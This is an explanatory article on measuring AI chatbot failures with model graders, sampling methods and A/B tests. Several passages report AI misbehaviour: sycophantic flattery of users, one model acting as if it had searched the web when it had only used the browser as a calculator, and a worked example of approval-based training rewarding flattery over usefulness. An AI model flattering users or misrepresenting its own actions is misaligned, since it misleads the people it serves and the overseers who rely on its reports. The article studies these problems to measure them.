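A grader's mistakes can distort offline and live results by very different amounts, even when the same grader scores both. Many responses on a challenge set are real failures, so a few false alarms have little effect on the measured failure rate. In live traffic, nearly every response is acceptable, so false alarms can outnumber real failures.

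A grader's *sensitivity* is the share of real failures that it flags, and its *specificity* is the share of acceptable responses that it passes. Let *t* be the true failure rate. The flagged responses consist of the failures the grader catches and the acceptable responses it flags by mistake, so

Reported rate = sensitivity × *t* + (1 − specificity) × (1 − *t*).

Suppose a grader has 90% sensitivity and 99% specificity, and a new model fails half as often as the old one.

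| | Challenge set | Live traffic |
|---|---|---|
| True rate, old model | 20% | 0.1% |
| Reported rate, old model | 18.8% | 1.09% |
| Share of flags that are real | 96% | 8% |
| Reported rate, new model | 9.9% | 1.04% |
| Reported fall | 47% | 4% |

The model has improved by half in both settings, but the live metric barely changes. A larger live sample would only make the 1.04% estimate more precise.

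A grader's false positives distort the measured failure rate more when failures are rarer. On the mental-health challenge set in OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the August version of GPT-5 failed 73% of the time. A grader that wrongly flagged 1% of acceptable responses would have added only about 0.3 percentage points to that figure. In live traffic, Williams and colleagues measured 5.2 mental-health failures per 100,000 turns for GPT-5.4. With the same 1% error rate, the measured rate would have been about 1,000 per 100,000.

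OpenAI's reported rate of 5.2 per 100,000 includes any false alarms, so its grader's specificity on ordinary traffic must be at least about 99.995%, far above 99%. Even at that level, most of the flagged responses could be false alarms.

Pinterest has the same problem when it measures how often users see content that breaks its rules. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* that when the true rate is 0.1%, wrongly flagging 0.1% of acceptable items makes about half of all flags false. They therefore tune their model grader mainly to avoid false alarms, as long as it still catches enough violations.

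### Correcting the reported rate

If the evaluator knows the grader's sensitivity and specificity, the equation can be solved for the true rate:

*t* = (reported rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

Rogan and Gladen published this formula in 1978 for medical screening tests. In the live example, it gives (1.089% − 1%) / 0.89, or 0.1%, which is the true rate.

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, applied the formula to model graders and added a confidence interval that accounts for uncertainty in both the grader's error rates and the test. They estimated the win rates of six chatbots from GPT-4.1-mini's grades, using people's votes on a tenth of the comparisons to measure its errors. The correction brought the average bias close to zero for all six. The uncorrected grades sometimes ranked the chatbots in the wrong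 order.

When failures are rare, the formula is sensitive to small errors in specificity. If the true specificity is 99.1% but the evaluator enters 99%, a reported failure rate of 0.99% is corrected to slightly below zero. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used GPT-5.4 to judge whether two reviewers had raised similar points, and set negative corrected rates to zero. In the researchers' check, GPT-5.4 wrongly labeled 3 of 94 dissimilar pairs as similar (3.2%), so any reported rate below 3.2% becomes zero. With only three errors, the true false-positive rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 1% to 9%.

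A weak grader also makes the denominator small, which magnifies every error in the numerator, as *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) points out. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes an extreme case, a grader that caught only about 20% of known defects in agents that handle customers' transactions. If such a grader reports a defect rate of 10%, the true rate is between 29% and 56%, depending on the grader's sensitivity and specificity. The grader in the paper flagged nothing in one set of conversations, so no formula can recover the defect rate for that set from its output.

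Challenge sets contain enough failures to measure a grader's sensitivity, but using error rates measured there to correct live results may bias them. Lee and colleagues show that the Rogan-Gladen formula stays unbiased if only the true failure rate differs between the challenge set and live traffic, but the grader's specificity may differ too. At Pinterest, most false alarms were borderline cases, which are presumably more common in a challenge set than in everyday conversations. Specificity measured on the challenge set would then be too low for live traffic, making the corrected live failure rate too low as well. Dobi and colleagues avoid this by having people check a random part of the same daily sample that the model grades.

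### Combining model grades with human labels

*Prediction-powered inference* doesn't need separate estimates of sensitivity and specificity. The model grades every response, people grade a random few, and the evaluator uses the difference on those few to adjust the total:

Estimate = model's rate on all responses + (human rate − model's rate on the shared sample).

For example, a model flags 18.8% of 10,000 responses. People label 500 of these and find failures in 20.8%, while the model flagged 19.6% of the same 500. The adjusted failure rate is 18.8 + (20.8 − 19.6), or 20.0%. The labeled responses must come from the traffic being measured, not from a set of challenge prompts, because the size of the adjustment depends on how common failures are in that traffic.

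A later version, PPI++, multiplies the contribution of the model's grades by a weight, usually between 0 and 1, that minimizes the noise in the estimate. With the grader from the table and a very large number of model grades, the best weight is about 0.93 on the challenge set and 0.08 in live traffic. Adding the model grades makes each human label as informative as almost six human labels alone on the challenge set but only 1.08 in live traffic, so the company might as well rely on the human labels alone there.

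Lee and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about the Rogan-Gladen correction. They tested seven graders on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote between two chatbots' answers. None was accurate enough for the corrected estimate to beat one made by applying the same human labels directly to the responses, though GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on an easier benchmark. Their condition for when the correction helps implies that even a grader with 99% sensitivity and specificity is worth using this way only if the true rate is between about 1% and 99%.

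When failures are rare, having people read the responses that the grader flagged takes much less work than having them read a random sample. The true rate equals the reported rate times the share of flags that are real, divided by the grader's sensitivity. In the live example, 1,000 flagged responses would contain about 83 real failures, give or take nine, which is enough to estimate the rate of caught failures to within about 10%. A random sample of 1,000 responses would probably contain only one failure. GPT-5.4's live sample of some 700,000 conversations should have produced about 36 flags for mental health, few enough for one person to read in a day.

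To find the failures that the grader missed, people would have to search the unflagged responses, where only about one in 10,000 is a failure in this example. But if the grader misses the same share of failures with both models, the misses don't affect the percentage change in failure rate between them.

### Agreement with people

These corrections all treat the human labels as the truth. For the GPT-5 system card, people independently checked the same factual claims as OpenAI's hallucination grader and agreed with it 75% of the time. OpenAI inspected the disagreements and found that the grader tended to be right about errors the people had missed. This is plausible, since the grader could search the web and people can miss errors when they're bored. If so, a Rogan-Gladen correction based on the human labels would have made the result less accurate. But inspecting disagreements can't reveal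 errors that both missed, and OpenAI was judging its own grader.

An agreement rate alone doesn't show a grader's sensitivity (the share of false claims it flags) or specificity (the share of true claims it approves). Suppose 5 of 100 claims are false. A grader that approves every claim agrees with perfect human checkers 95% of the time and gives a hallucination rate of zero. A grader that catches all five false claims but wrongly flags 25 true ones agrees 75% of the time and gives a hallucination rate of 30%. An evaluator needs both sensitivity and specificity to know how a grader's errors affect a result.

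### Yes-or-no verdicts and graded scales

Sycophancy comes in degrees, so a yes-or-no grader needs a cutoff. *The Granularity Gap* (Keough, 2026) used Gemini 3.0 Pro Preview to grade 8,830 responses by eight Gemini models to prompts designed to invite sycophancy. The grader scored each response from 1 to 5 for sycophancy and separately for whether the model had refused. Keough converted the refusal score to pass or fail and compared it with the sycophancy score.

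| Sycophancy score | Number of responses | Share failed by the verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 2 (little or none) | 6,429 | 0.3% |
| 2 to 3 (mild) | 395 | 4.3% |
| 3 to 4 (moderate) | 1,760 | 6.3% |
| 4 to 5 (severe) | 246 | 95.9% |

The pass-or-fail verdict explained only 29% of the variation in sycophancy scores. In one case, a user claimed to have invented a color called "Blellow", and the model called the user a visionary. The response got the maximum sycophancy score but passed, because nothing in the request called for a refusal. Much of the gap therefore comes from the verdict measuring refusal instead of sycophancy, and a yes-or-no question about sycophancy would probably match the scores more closely.

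The cutoff would still matter. The sycophancy rate in Keough's data is 2.8% with a cutoff score of 4 and 22.7% with a cutoff of 3. A test and a live metric that used the same scale on the same responses could therefore differ eightfold if their cutoffs were different.

A cutoff can also hide or exaggerate an improvement. Suppose a tenth of a model's answers score 1.0 for sycophancy on a scale from 0 to 1, the rest score 0, and a new version lowers the 1.0s to 0.4. The average score falls by 60%. With a cutoff of 0.5, the share of answers counted as sycophantic falls by 100%, and with a cutoff of 0.3 it doesn't fall at all. OpenAI measured GPT-5's sycophancy as a score offline and as a prevalence in live traffic, so the close match between the two percentage falls may be partly luck.

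Graded scores aren't necessarily more reliable. When four models graded 1,200 of the responses, the gap between their highest and lowest scores averaged 1.66 points for moderately sycophantic responses and 0.14 for those with little or no sycophancy. A cutoff in the moderate range would fall where graders disagree most. Keough's comparison with human ratings is also weak, because the five raters included the author and three family members.

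### Claims, responses, turns, conversations and users

Two measurements can also disagree because they count different things. For gpt-5-main, false claims fell by 26%, while responses with a major error fell by 44%. Part of this difference arises because the first figure includes minor errors and the second doesn't. The rest may come from how many claims each response contained and how the errors were distributed.

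If 1.1% of claims are false and errors are independent, a response with 20 claims has a 20% chance of containing at least one error. With 30 claims, the chance is 28%. A new model that writes longer answers can therefore produce more responses with errors even if it is just as accurate per claim. Adding safe claims to its answers can also lower its rate of false claims without reducing the number of errors users see.

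Going from turns to conversations has a similar effect. At a rate of 250 failures per 100,000 turns, or 0.25%, the share of 20-turn conversations with at least one failure would be

1 − (1 − 0.0025)²⁰ = 4.9%

if turns were independent. They aren't, because a conversation usually stays with one user and one subject, and a model that has flattered someone once tends to continue. If each affected conversation contained five failures, only 1% of conversations would be affected. If all 20 turns failed together, it would be 0.25%. A company that knows only the rate per turn therefore can't tell whether many users had one bad answer or a few had a terrible evening.

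OpenAI's estimates suggest that messages showing signs of crisis cluster strongly by user. According to City AM's article *ChatGPT*, OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.07% of weekly users, about 560,000 people, show possible signs of psychosis or mania, and that 0.15% show signs of suicidal thinking. The share of messages with signs of suicidal thinking was about 0.05%. If the average user sent 20 messages a week and these signs occurred independently across messages, they would appear in about 1% of users, nearly seven times OpenAI's estimate. Part of the gap may reflect a stricter definition for users, but such messages very likely come mostly from the same people.

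These percentages are also very sensitive to false alarms, and OpenAI warned that such rare events are hard to measure. If its classifier wrongly flagged one user in 2,000, those errors would account for 0.05 of the 0.07 percentage points for psychosis and mania.

The share of ChatGPT messages that show signs of suicidal thinking describes users, not failures by the model. If 0.05% of messages showed such signs and the model answered 2% of those badly, the failure rate would be 2% of the relevant messages but only 1 in 100,000 of all messages. The second figure could fall because fewer people in crisis used the product, even if the model answered them no better.

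Someone who uses a chatbot for the same chore every day will notice whether it is right every time, and models score lower on that measure than on single answers. *Humanity's First Exam* (2026), a benchmark by Kelly and colleagues at Google, has 544 questions that people find easy, arranged in 136 families of four variants. Given several tries, the 18 models it tested could answer nearly every question correctly, but their results varied considerably across repeated tries and slight changes to a question. Such a gap is expected, because a model that is right 97% of the time, independently, would answer all four variants correctly only 89% of the time, even with one try at each.

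### How rare a failure can a sample rule out?

If an evaluator grades *n* randomly chosen responses and the true failure rate is *r*, the chance of finding no failures is (1 − *r*)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% gives *r* ≈ 3/*n*, which statisticians call the *rule of three*. After 1,000 responses with no failures, the true rate could be as high as 300 per 100,000 at 95% confidence. That is more than twice the highest live rate of disallowed content that Williams and colleagues found for GPT-5.4, 110 per 100,000 for sexual content. Ruling out a rate above 1 per 100,000 takes about 300,000 responses with no failures. The rule also assumes that the grader catches every failure.

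Before they looked at GPT-5.4's live traffic, Williams and colleagues set a stricter standard for misconduct that nobody was tracking yet. They assumed that there would be at most ten new kinds, and that their automated audit would always recognize one that appeared at least ten times in the sample. They wanted at most a 5% chance of missing any of them, so each could have at most a 0.5% chance of appearing fewer than ten times. This requires an expected count of about 20, which in a sample of roughly 700,000 conversations gives a threshold rate of 20/700,000, or about 0.003%.

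The audit found no new kind of misconduct. Under these assumptions, any that existed was probably rarer than 0.003%, but in a product that gives a billion answers a day, that could still be more than 28,000 cases daily. The weakest part of this estimate is the assumption about the audit. It is supported by evidence that the audit would have caught one earlier misbehavior, in which GPT-5.1 used its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched. That misbehavior was fairly common, and a subtler one might go unrecognized after ten or even a hundred appearances.

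### Oversampling likely failures

A company can make its sample more informative by giving suspicious conversations a higher chance of being graded. To correct for this, it weights each graded conversation by 1 divided by its chance of being selected, so one with a 50% chance counts as two.

Suppose a million conversations contain 100 failures, and a classifier marks 10,000 conversations as risky, including 80 of the failures. A random sample of 10,000 from the full million would contain about one failure. If the company instead grades 5,000 risky conversations and 5,000 of the others, it will find about 40 failures among the risky ones. Each counts as two because only half of the risky conversations were graded, so they add about 80 to the estimate. The other 20 failures are spread over 990,000 conversations, and the sample will usually contain none of them. About one time in ten it will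 contain one, which counts as 198 and raises the estimate to about 278. The estimate is right on average, but it is usually too low and occasionally far too high.

At Pinterest, sampling by a risk score made violations 6 to 11 times as common in the sample, depending on the policy. In a simulation by Dobi and colleagues, weighting risky items too heavily made the confidence interval almost three times as wide as moderate weighting did.

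The same idea works for a single prompt on which a model rarely fails. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) altered a model's internal activity to make it misbehave more often, then sampled answers from the altered model. They weighted each bad answer by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered one. This method, called *importance sampling*, needed 10 to 20 times fewer answers to match estimates from plain sampling, and could estimate a probability of about 1 in 10,000 from 500 answers.

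The method also worked for sycophancy and hallucination, though only on 20 leading prompts for each and with two small open models. It requires access to the model's weights, so outside evaluators can't use it on ChatGPT or Claude. A precise estimate for one prompt also may not hold for a paraphrase. When another model reworded a question about spreading xenophobic attitudes, the chance of a harmful answer from Microsoft's Phi-4 rose from about one in a million to 19%.

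Repeated sampling can also reveal differences between models that look alike on a single try. Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B each gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of 313 harmful requests when they answered each request once, always choosing the most likely next word. With 10,000 randomly sampled answers per request, Llama gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of the requests and Qwen to 64%.

### Extrapolating from a small test

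In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) try to predict failures that a small test is unlikely to contain. For each test prompt, they estimate the probability *p* that the model misbehaves, even if no single answer showed misbehavior. They then measure how the highest *p* grows as the number of prompts increases. In their data, each tenfold increase in prompts tends to multiply −log *p* for the prompt with the highest *p* by about the same factor.

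For example, suppose the worst of 100 prompts has a 0.1% chance of producing the behavior and the worst of 1,000 has a 1% chance. The tenfold increase in prompts multiplies −log₁₀ *p* by two-thirds, from 3 to 2. Multiplying by two-thirds again gives 1.33, so the worst of 10,000 prompts should have a chance of about 4.6%. For 100,000 prompts, the forecast is 13%. The actual method fits a line to the ten riskiest test prompts instead of using two points.

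The researchers tested this mainly on requests for instructions to make dangerous chemicals and biological substances. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the worst case among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true probability. A factor of ten is a large error when comparing two models, but forecasts this accurate may be enough to warn a company that a serious failure is likely after launch.

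The forecasts assume that live prompts resemble the test prompts, and the researchers tested the forecasts only on deployments up to about 1,000 times larger than the test. The worst prompt's failure probability is also a poor guide to how often failures occur in live traffic, which depends on all the prompts. To estimate the chance of at least one failure in a deployment, the researchers draw a failure probability for every expected prompt, using the extrapolated values for the riskiest. With enough prompts, a failure can be likely even if each prompt has only a tiny chance of causing one.

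## How A/B tests of language models work

An A/B test runs on live traffic, so nobody has to guess what users will ask or how they will react to the answers. The result still depends on the design of the experiment, and testing a language model raises some problems that testing a new button doesn't.

### The procedure

The company first decides what to randomize. For a chatbot, it should usually randomize users rather than messages. If each message went to a randomly chosen model, both models would write parts of the same conversation and build on each other's answers. Randomizing whole conversations avoids this, but one model can still influence the next chat through memory.

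To assign users, companies often hash each account ID into a number that looks random but is always the same for that ID. In *Enabling Creative Exploration for Vibe Design Agents*, Zhang, Bui and colleagues (2026) describe such a test at Google Labs, for a tool that designs app screens from written requests. They hashed users into 1,000 buckets. After four days on a smaller scale, they gave 100 buckets the existing version and another 100 a version that chose among several designs before writing any code.

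The company then checks that the groups have the intended sizes. Suppose 100,000 users were meant to be split evenly, but the groups contain 50,500 and 49,500. Chance would produce a gap that large in only about one of 600 tests, so a fault is more likely, such as one version crashing before it records the user. Engineers call such a gap a *sample ratio mismatch*.

Both versions run over the same dates, with everything else about the product unchanged. The company draws a random sample of responses from each group, removes the version labels, mixes the responses and gives them all to the same grader. It removes the labels because people who know which answers come from the new model may grade them more leniently. Mixing the responses keeps a change in the grader from affecting one version more than the other. The company then compares the two failure rates and calculates a confidence interval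 for the difference.

### Why both versions run at the same time

A company could instead measure the old version in March and the new one in April. The difference would then have two parts:

New in April − Old in March = (New in April − Old in April) + (Old in April − Old in March).

The change in a metric after a new version launches combines the effect of the new version with drift, which includes changes in users' requests and in the rest of the product. An A/B test measures the new version's effect directly because both groups use the product during the same period.

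Midway through the 54 days of Google's test, the company upgraded the underlying models for both groups. Among users of the existing version, the share of conversations in which people asked for corrections fell from 39.78% before the upgrade to 37.57% after it. The version with design sampling had a slightly higher rate after the upgrade, about 37.9%, though the difference could easily be chance. If Google had introduced design sampling for everyone on the day of the upgrade, a before-and-after comparison would have shown a 4.7% relative fall in corrections, and the team might have credited design sampling with an improvement it didn't cause.

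### How many responses to grade

Let *p*₁ and *p*₂ be the failure rates of the two versions. Companies commonly use a two-sided test at the 5% level, which reports a difference 5% of the time when there is none. They also want 80% *power*, an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of the expected size. The number of independent turns they need to grade for each version is about

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)².

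The 1.96 comes from the 5% level and the 0.84 from the 80% power. For a fall from 250 to 200 failures per 100,000 turns, the calculation is 7.85 × 0.00449 / 0.00000025, or about 141,000 turns per version. A fall from 5 to 2.5 per 100,000 is proportionally larger but requires about 940,000 turns per version, because failures are so rare that even this many turns would include only about 47 for the old version and 24 for the new one.

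These figures hold only if the grader makes no mistakes. If it wrongly flagged 100 of every 100,000 acceptable turns, the first test would need about 203,000 turns per version and the second about 26 million.

The sample sizes of 141,000 and 940,000 turns also assume that turns are independent, but turns from the same user tend to resemble each other. If the company grades *m* turns per user and the correlation between them is *r*, it must multiply the sample size by 1 + (*m* − 1)*r*. With ten turns per user and a correlation of 0.1, the factor is 1.9, which raises the sample sizes to about 268,000 and 1.8 million. If there were no real difference, a company that analyzed these turns as independent would report one about 15% of the time instead of 5%.

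Grading one turn per user removes the need for this adjustment. The first test would then require 141,000 graded turns instead of 268,000, but from 141,000 users instead of 26,800. Each user would also count equally, whereas a rate per turn gives more weight to heavy users. Weighting each graded turn by the user's total number of turns recovers the rate per turn but makes the estimate noisier.

Data from before the test can reduce the noise. If a user already had many bad answers before the test, the new version didn't cause all of their high rate during it. The CUPED method subtracts the part that a user's earlier behavior predicts. If the correlation between a user's results before and during the test is *c*, the variance is multiplied by 1 − *c*². In the example with ten turns per user, ten earlier turns would have a correlation of about 0.53 with the later ones, which would cut the required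 sample from 268,000 to about 194,000.

But the company would also have to grade 194,000 earlier turns for each version, so it would do more grading in total. The method works better for metrics the company already records for everyone, such as time spent.

### When the versions change the conversation

Random assignment makes the two groups of users comparable, but the two model versions answer comparable messages only in their first response after assignment. After that, differences between the groups also reflect how each version has changed the conversation and which users have left.

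A failure rate per turn can mislead when the new version changes how many messages users send. Suppose the old version has 200 failures per 100,000 turns and each user sends it ten messages a week, while the new one has 150 failures per 100,000 turns and each user sends it twenty. The rate per turn has fallen by 25%, but the number of failures per user has risen by 50%. Experimenters therefore usually report failures per assigned user as well as per turn, and compare first responses separately. Comparing first responses isolates how the models answer similar prompts, while failures per user include the effects of the changed conversations.

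Users who leave can distort other averages too. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) reports Meta's A/B tests of chatbots that play characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Meta measures "depth" as the average amount of engagement among users who engaged at all. Suppose 60 users spend ten minutes with a chatbot and 40 spend two minutes, for an average of 6.8 minutes. If a new version drives away the 40 light users, the average rises to ten minutes although nobody spends any longer. Meta also reports "breadth", the average share of days on which assigned users engaged, and this measure would fall.

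Analysts keep every user in their assigned group, including those who leave or switch to another model. This keeps the groups comparable but makes the measured effect smaller. If a fifth of the users assigned to a new model never use it, the measured difference shrinks to 80% of its full size, and the test needs about 1.6 times as many users to detect it. In Google's test, daily active users were 1.3% lower with design sampling, and Zhang and colleagues couldn't tell whether people had left or the groups had been uneven from the start.

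### Novelty and old memories

In the first days of a test, users may react to the change itself. They may test the new model with trick questions, or complain about a tone they later get used to. Experimenters can address this by running the test longer and plotting the difference by the number of days since each user first saw the new version. Nine days into Google's test, a check showed an increase in corrections that had disappeared by the end. The temporary increase could have been due to novelty or chance.

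Even a longer A/B test may be too short to detect slow effects. *From Offline Proxies to Online Decisions* (Li, Nath and colleagues, 2026) compares results after three and seven days in A/B tests of a conversational assistant at Meta. In 87.8% of 286 comparisons, both results fell into the same category (better, worse or unclear). No comparison that was significant at both points changed direction. This supports using three-day tests to find effects that appear within a week, but provides no evidence about effects that take months.

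Memory can distort a test less visibly, because the new model starts with notes and conversation histories that the old model helped to create. If the old model's notes recorded users' opinions without its objections to them, the new model may flatter those users for weeks. The company can compare people who joined after the test began, since they have no old memories, but new users may differ from established ones. It can also discard data from the first weeks, if newer memories replace most of the old ones during that time. Companies can randomize users again for each test to keep the effects of one from carrying over into the next.

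### Groups of users

A change can affect some users more than others. In its early A/B tests of GPT-5, for example, OpenAI found a somewhat larger fall in sycophancy among paid users than among free users. To learn whether such a difference is real, the analyst has to test the difference itself, because one effect can be statistically significant and the other not even when the true effects are the same.

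Detecting a difference in effect between two equally large groups of users takes four times the sample needed to detect an overall effect of the same size. Companies can avoid many false discoveries by choosing a few important groups before they see the results.

### Guardrails and many metrics

Most A/B tests have a main metric and several guardrail metrics, which must not get worse. A common rule is to launch if no guardrail shows a statistically significant decline. Small tests pass this rule easily because they can detect only large declines.

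Gong, Liggett and colleagues (2026), in *Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot*, used the rule for Microsoft's coding assistant, but also looked at how much uncertainty remained. When they tested the final version, the number of suggested characters that programmers accepted and kept for at least 30 seconds fell by 3.25%, with a 95% confidence interval from a fall of 8.9% to a rise of 2.4%. The decline wasn't statistically significant, but the test didn't rule out a substantial one.

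A *non-inferiority test* reverses the burden of proof. The company decides in advance how large a decline it would accept, and the version passes only if the confidence interval excludes any larger decline. With a margin of 5%, the Copilot result would fail. Google's correction rate would pass, because its interval over the full test ran from a 2.0% improvement to a 2.7% worsening. If a behavior occurs in 250 of every 100,000 turns and the versions are in fact equally good, ruling out an increase of 25 per 100,000 would take about 626,000 graded turns per version, before any adjustment for clustering.

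Requiring a version to pass many such tests makes it hard to launch a good one. With ten independent guardrails and 80% power for each, a version that is no worse on any of them passes all ten only 11% of the time. Companies therefore need more power for each guardrail or fewer guardrails. A guardrail also detects harm only in what it measures, and OpenAI had none for sycophancy when it launched the April 2025 version of GPT-4o.

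Checking many metrics for improvements creates the opposite risk, that one will appear to improve by chance. With twelve independent metrics and a 5% significance threshold, there is a 46% chance of at least one significant result when nothing has changed. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the threshold by the number of metrics. In the Copilot test, the final version reduced dismissed suggestions by 10.06%, with a p-value of 0.045, which is below 0.05 but far above the corrected threshold of 0.0042. The 11% reduction in waiting time remained significant after the correction.

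Microsoft also tried 24 candidates over the whole project. The measured improvement of the best one is probably too large, because choosing the best result tends to favor a candidate that was lucky as well as good. A second test of the winner with new users would give a fairer estimate. Checking results every day and stopping at the first significant one also produces false discoveries, unless the company uses a stricter threshold designed for repeated checks.

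### Slow harms and long-term outcomes

Most of Microsoft's tests ran for one or two weeks. That may be long enough to count bad answers, but it is too short to detect a user slowly becoming dependent on a chatbot. The usual remedy is a *long-term holdout*, in which a small random group keeps the old version for months after everyone else has switched to the new one.

Holdouts also measure the combined effect of several launches. Microsoft replaced its three Copilot models in two steps and tested each against the version then in use. It never compared the final version directly with the original, and Gong and colleagues warn against multiplying the two results because the tests had different users and dates. A holdout on the original version would have provided this comparison. But some users would have had to keep an older, possibly worse model, and the company would have had to keep running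 it.

Companies can also measure people's well-being directly instead of inferring it from their clicks. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a four-week study by MIT and OpenAI with 981 participants. The researchers asked participants to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day and randomly assigned each to one of nine combinations of chatbot (text, neutral voice or emotionally engaging voice) and conversation (personal, non-personal or open-ended). Questionnaires measured loneliness, time with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use, meaning compulsive use with harmful consequences.

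Participants with the engaging voice used the chatbot most, averaging 6.16 minutes a day, compared with 5.56 for the neutral voice and 4.35 for text. A test that measured only time spent would have ranked the engaging voice first without showing whether it was good for people. At equal daily use, participants with either voice were slightly less lonely and less dependent on the chatbot than those with text, but these advantages shrank or disappeared with heavy use. Participants assigned personal conversations were slightly lonelier but less dependent than those assigned open-ended ones.

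The comparison at equal use is hard to interpret because the voice affected how long people talked. If longer use does harm, the total effect of giving someone a voice chatbot is less favorable than these results suggest. Participants who used the chatbot more were lonelier, socialized less and were more dependent on it, but the researchers didn't randomize the amount of use, so it may be that lonely people talk to chatbots more.

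Across all conditions, loneliness and time with other people both fell slightly over the four weeks. The study had no group without a chatbot, so this is another before-and-after comparison, and the researchers note that holidays or the season could explain the declines.

When a company can't wait for a long-term outcome, it may use a short-term stand-in, which statisticians call a *surrogate*. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, looked for one at Meta. Users who gave a heart to a 10-percentage-point larger share of the responses they received on the first day had 8% higher odds of still being active in the second week. The same difference in thumbs up went with 5% higher odds, and in thumbs down with 7% lower odds.

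If users who give more hearts also stay longer, that doesn't show that a model that collects more hearts will keep more users. People who like chatbots may do both. It would be better to check, across many past A/B tests, whether the versions that collected more hearts also kept more users. Even if they did, the relationship might not hold for a new kind of change to the model.

### Do offline scores predict A/B results?

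Companies can run only a limited number of A/B tests, so some have checked whether offline scores could have predicted the results. They found correlations ranging from almost perfect to almost zero. They mostly tried to predict users' reactions, not how often failures such as sycophancy occur.

Han and colleagues found the strongest correlation, 0.95. They trained a model to predict whether a response would receive a heart, used it to score ten chatbot versions on the same 10,000 prompts, and compared the scores with the changes in heart reactions in A/B tests. With only ten versions, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.80 to 0.99. This was also a favorable case, because the offline score was built to predict the same reaction that the A/B tests measured, and Meta hadn't trained these versions directly to get hearts. The researchers warn that retention is much harder to predict.

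Training a chatbot to do well on an offline score can make the score a worse predictor of live results. Meta trained its character chatbots with a reward model, which predicts which of two responses people will prefer. On prompts from users, the reward model rated version 12's responses above its predecessor's 70.7% of the time, compared with 50% to 65% for most successful versions. But in the A/B test, engagement depth fell by 2.9% and breadth hardly changed. Version 12's win rate on prompts from internal testing was only 43.7%, which had been a warning sign. Nie and colleagues now treat win rates above 65% as a sign of trouble, though this limit is based largely on one failure.

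The study by Li and colleagues is the largest of these, with 489 comparisons from 27 experiments. Their offline score started with a classifier that predicted whether a user would return within six hours. They applied it to each model's answers in 4,832 fixed conversations, then combined the result with three other facts known before launch, including whether the new model belonged to a higher or lower capability tier than the old one. The score had a correlation of 0.961 with A/B results on older data, some of which they had used to develop the method.

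The more convincing test used 113 comparisons from eight experiments that ran after the researchers had fixed the formula. The formula predicted a clear change in 75 of them. The A/B test found a significant change in the same direction in 58 of those cases and no significant change in the other 17. The classifier alone predicted 72 changes, of which 24 were right and 31 were in the wrong direction.

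Most of this improvement came from comparisons between tiers, where the classifier alone was nearly always wrong. Among models of the same tier, the full formula was only slightly better than the classifier, and the difference may be due to chance. This limit matters because Meta mainly uses the score to choose between training checkpoints and between system prompts, usually within the same tier.

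Gong and colleagues at Microsoft found much weaker relationships when they compared five offline benchmarks with A/B results for 20 versions of Copilot's model, in two phases of development. The table shows some of the rank correlations. A correlation of 1 means the offline score put the versions in the same order as the A/B metric, and −1 means it reversed the order.

| Offline score | A/B metric | First phase | Second phase |
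|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated editing sessions | Suggestions accepted | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| Simulated editing sessions | Suggestions dismissed | 0.84 | 0.60 |
| Accuracy on multi-line code completion | Characters kept for 5 minutes | 0.22 | 0.36 |
| Ratio of acceptances to rejections predicted by a model | Suggestions dismissed | −0.71 | −0.45 |
| Ratio of acceptances to rejections predicted by a model | Characters kept for 5 minutes | 0.10 | −0.24 |

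None of these correlations was significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Versions that did better in simulated editing sessions tended to have more dismissed suggestions, perhaps because they made more suggestions of every kind. The predicted ratio of acceptances to rejections looks more useful, since a higher ratio was associated with fewer dismissals in both phases.

The benchmarks may still be useful despite these results. Each phase had only about ten tests, so a correlation would have to exceed roughly 0.65 to be significant even without the correction. Microsoft also used offline results to decide which versions to test on users, which removed many of the worst versions. A benchmark may be poor at ranking the good models that remain even if it can separate them from bad ones.

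An offline score can also be accurate but measure something different from the A/B test. *The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge for Large-Scale Recommendation Explanations* (2026) describes a streaming service that used a model to write explanations for its recommendations. A model grader that agreed well with people found few defects in the explanations, but this didn't show that viewers were better off with them. A five-week A/B test with tens of millions of members found that the explanations increased viewing of titles new to the member by 0.2%.

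## What ratings and return visits reward

A large, properly randomized and correctly analyzed A/B test can still favor the version that treats users worse, because it can only show which version does better on the outcome the company measures. When that outcome is users' approval, a version can win by being more useful or by flattering people more.

### How flattery can win

Suppose each version of a chatbot has a degree of usefulness *U* and a degree of flattery *F*, both on a scale from 0 to 10, and that users' approval is

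Approval = 0.8*U* + 0.2*F*.

In this example, users care four times as much about usefulness as about flattery, but flattery harms them slightly, so their benefit is *U* − 0.1*F*.

| | Usefulness | Flattery | Approval | Benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old version | 7.0 | 2.0 | 6.0 | 6.8 |
| New version | 6.5 | 6.0 | 6.4 | 5.9 |

The new version wins the A/B test because it is more flattering, even though it is less useful. With these weights, a new version wins whenever its gain in flattery is more than four times its loss in usefulness.

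Training a model on approval can have a stronger effect than using approval to choose between two finished versions. The same amount of training might raise usefulness by 0.1, which adds 0.08 to approval, or flattery by 1, which adds 0.2. In that case, the training will mostly produce flattery, because flattery is easier to increase.

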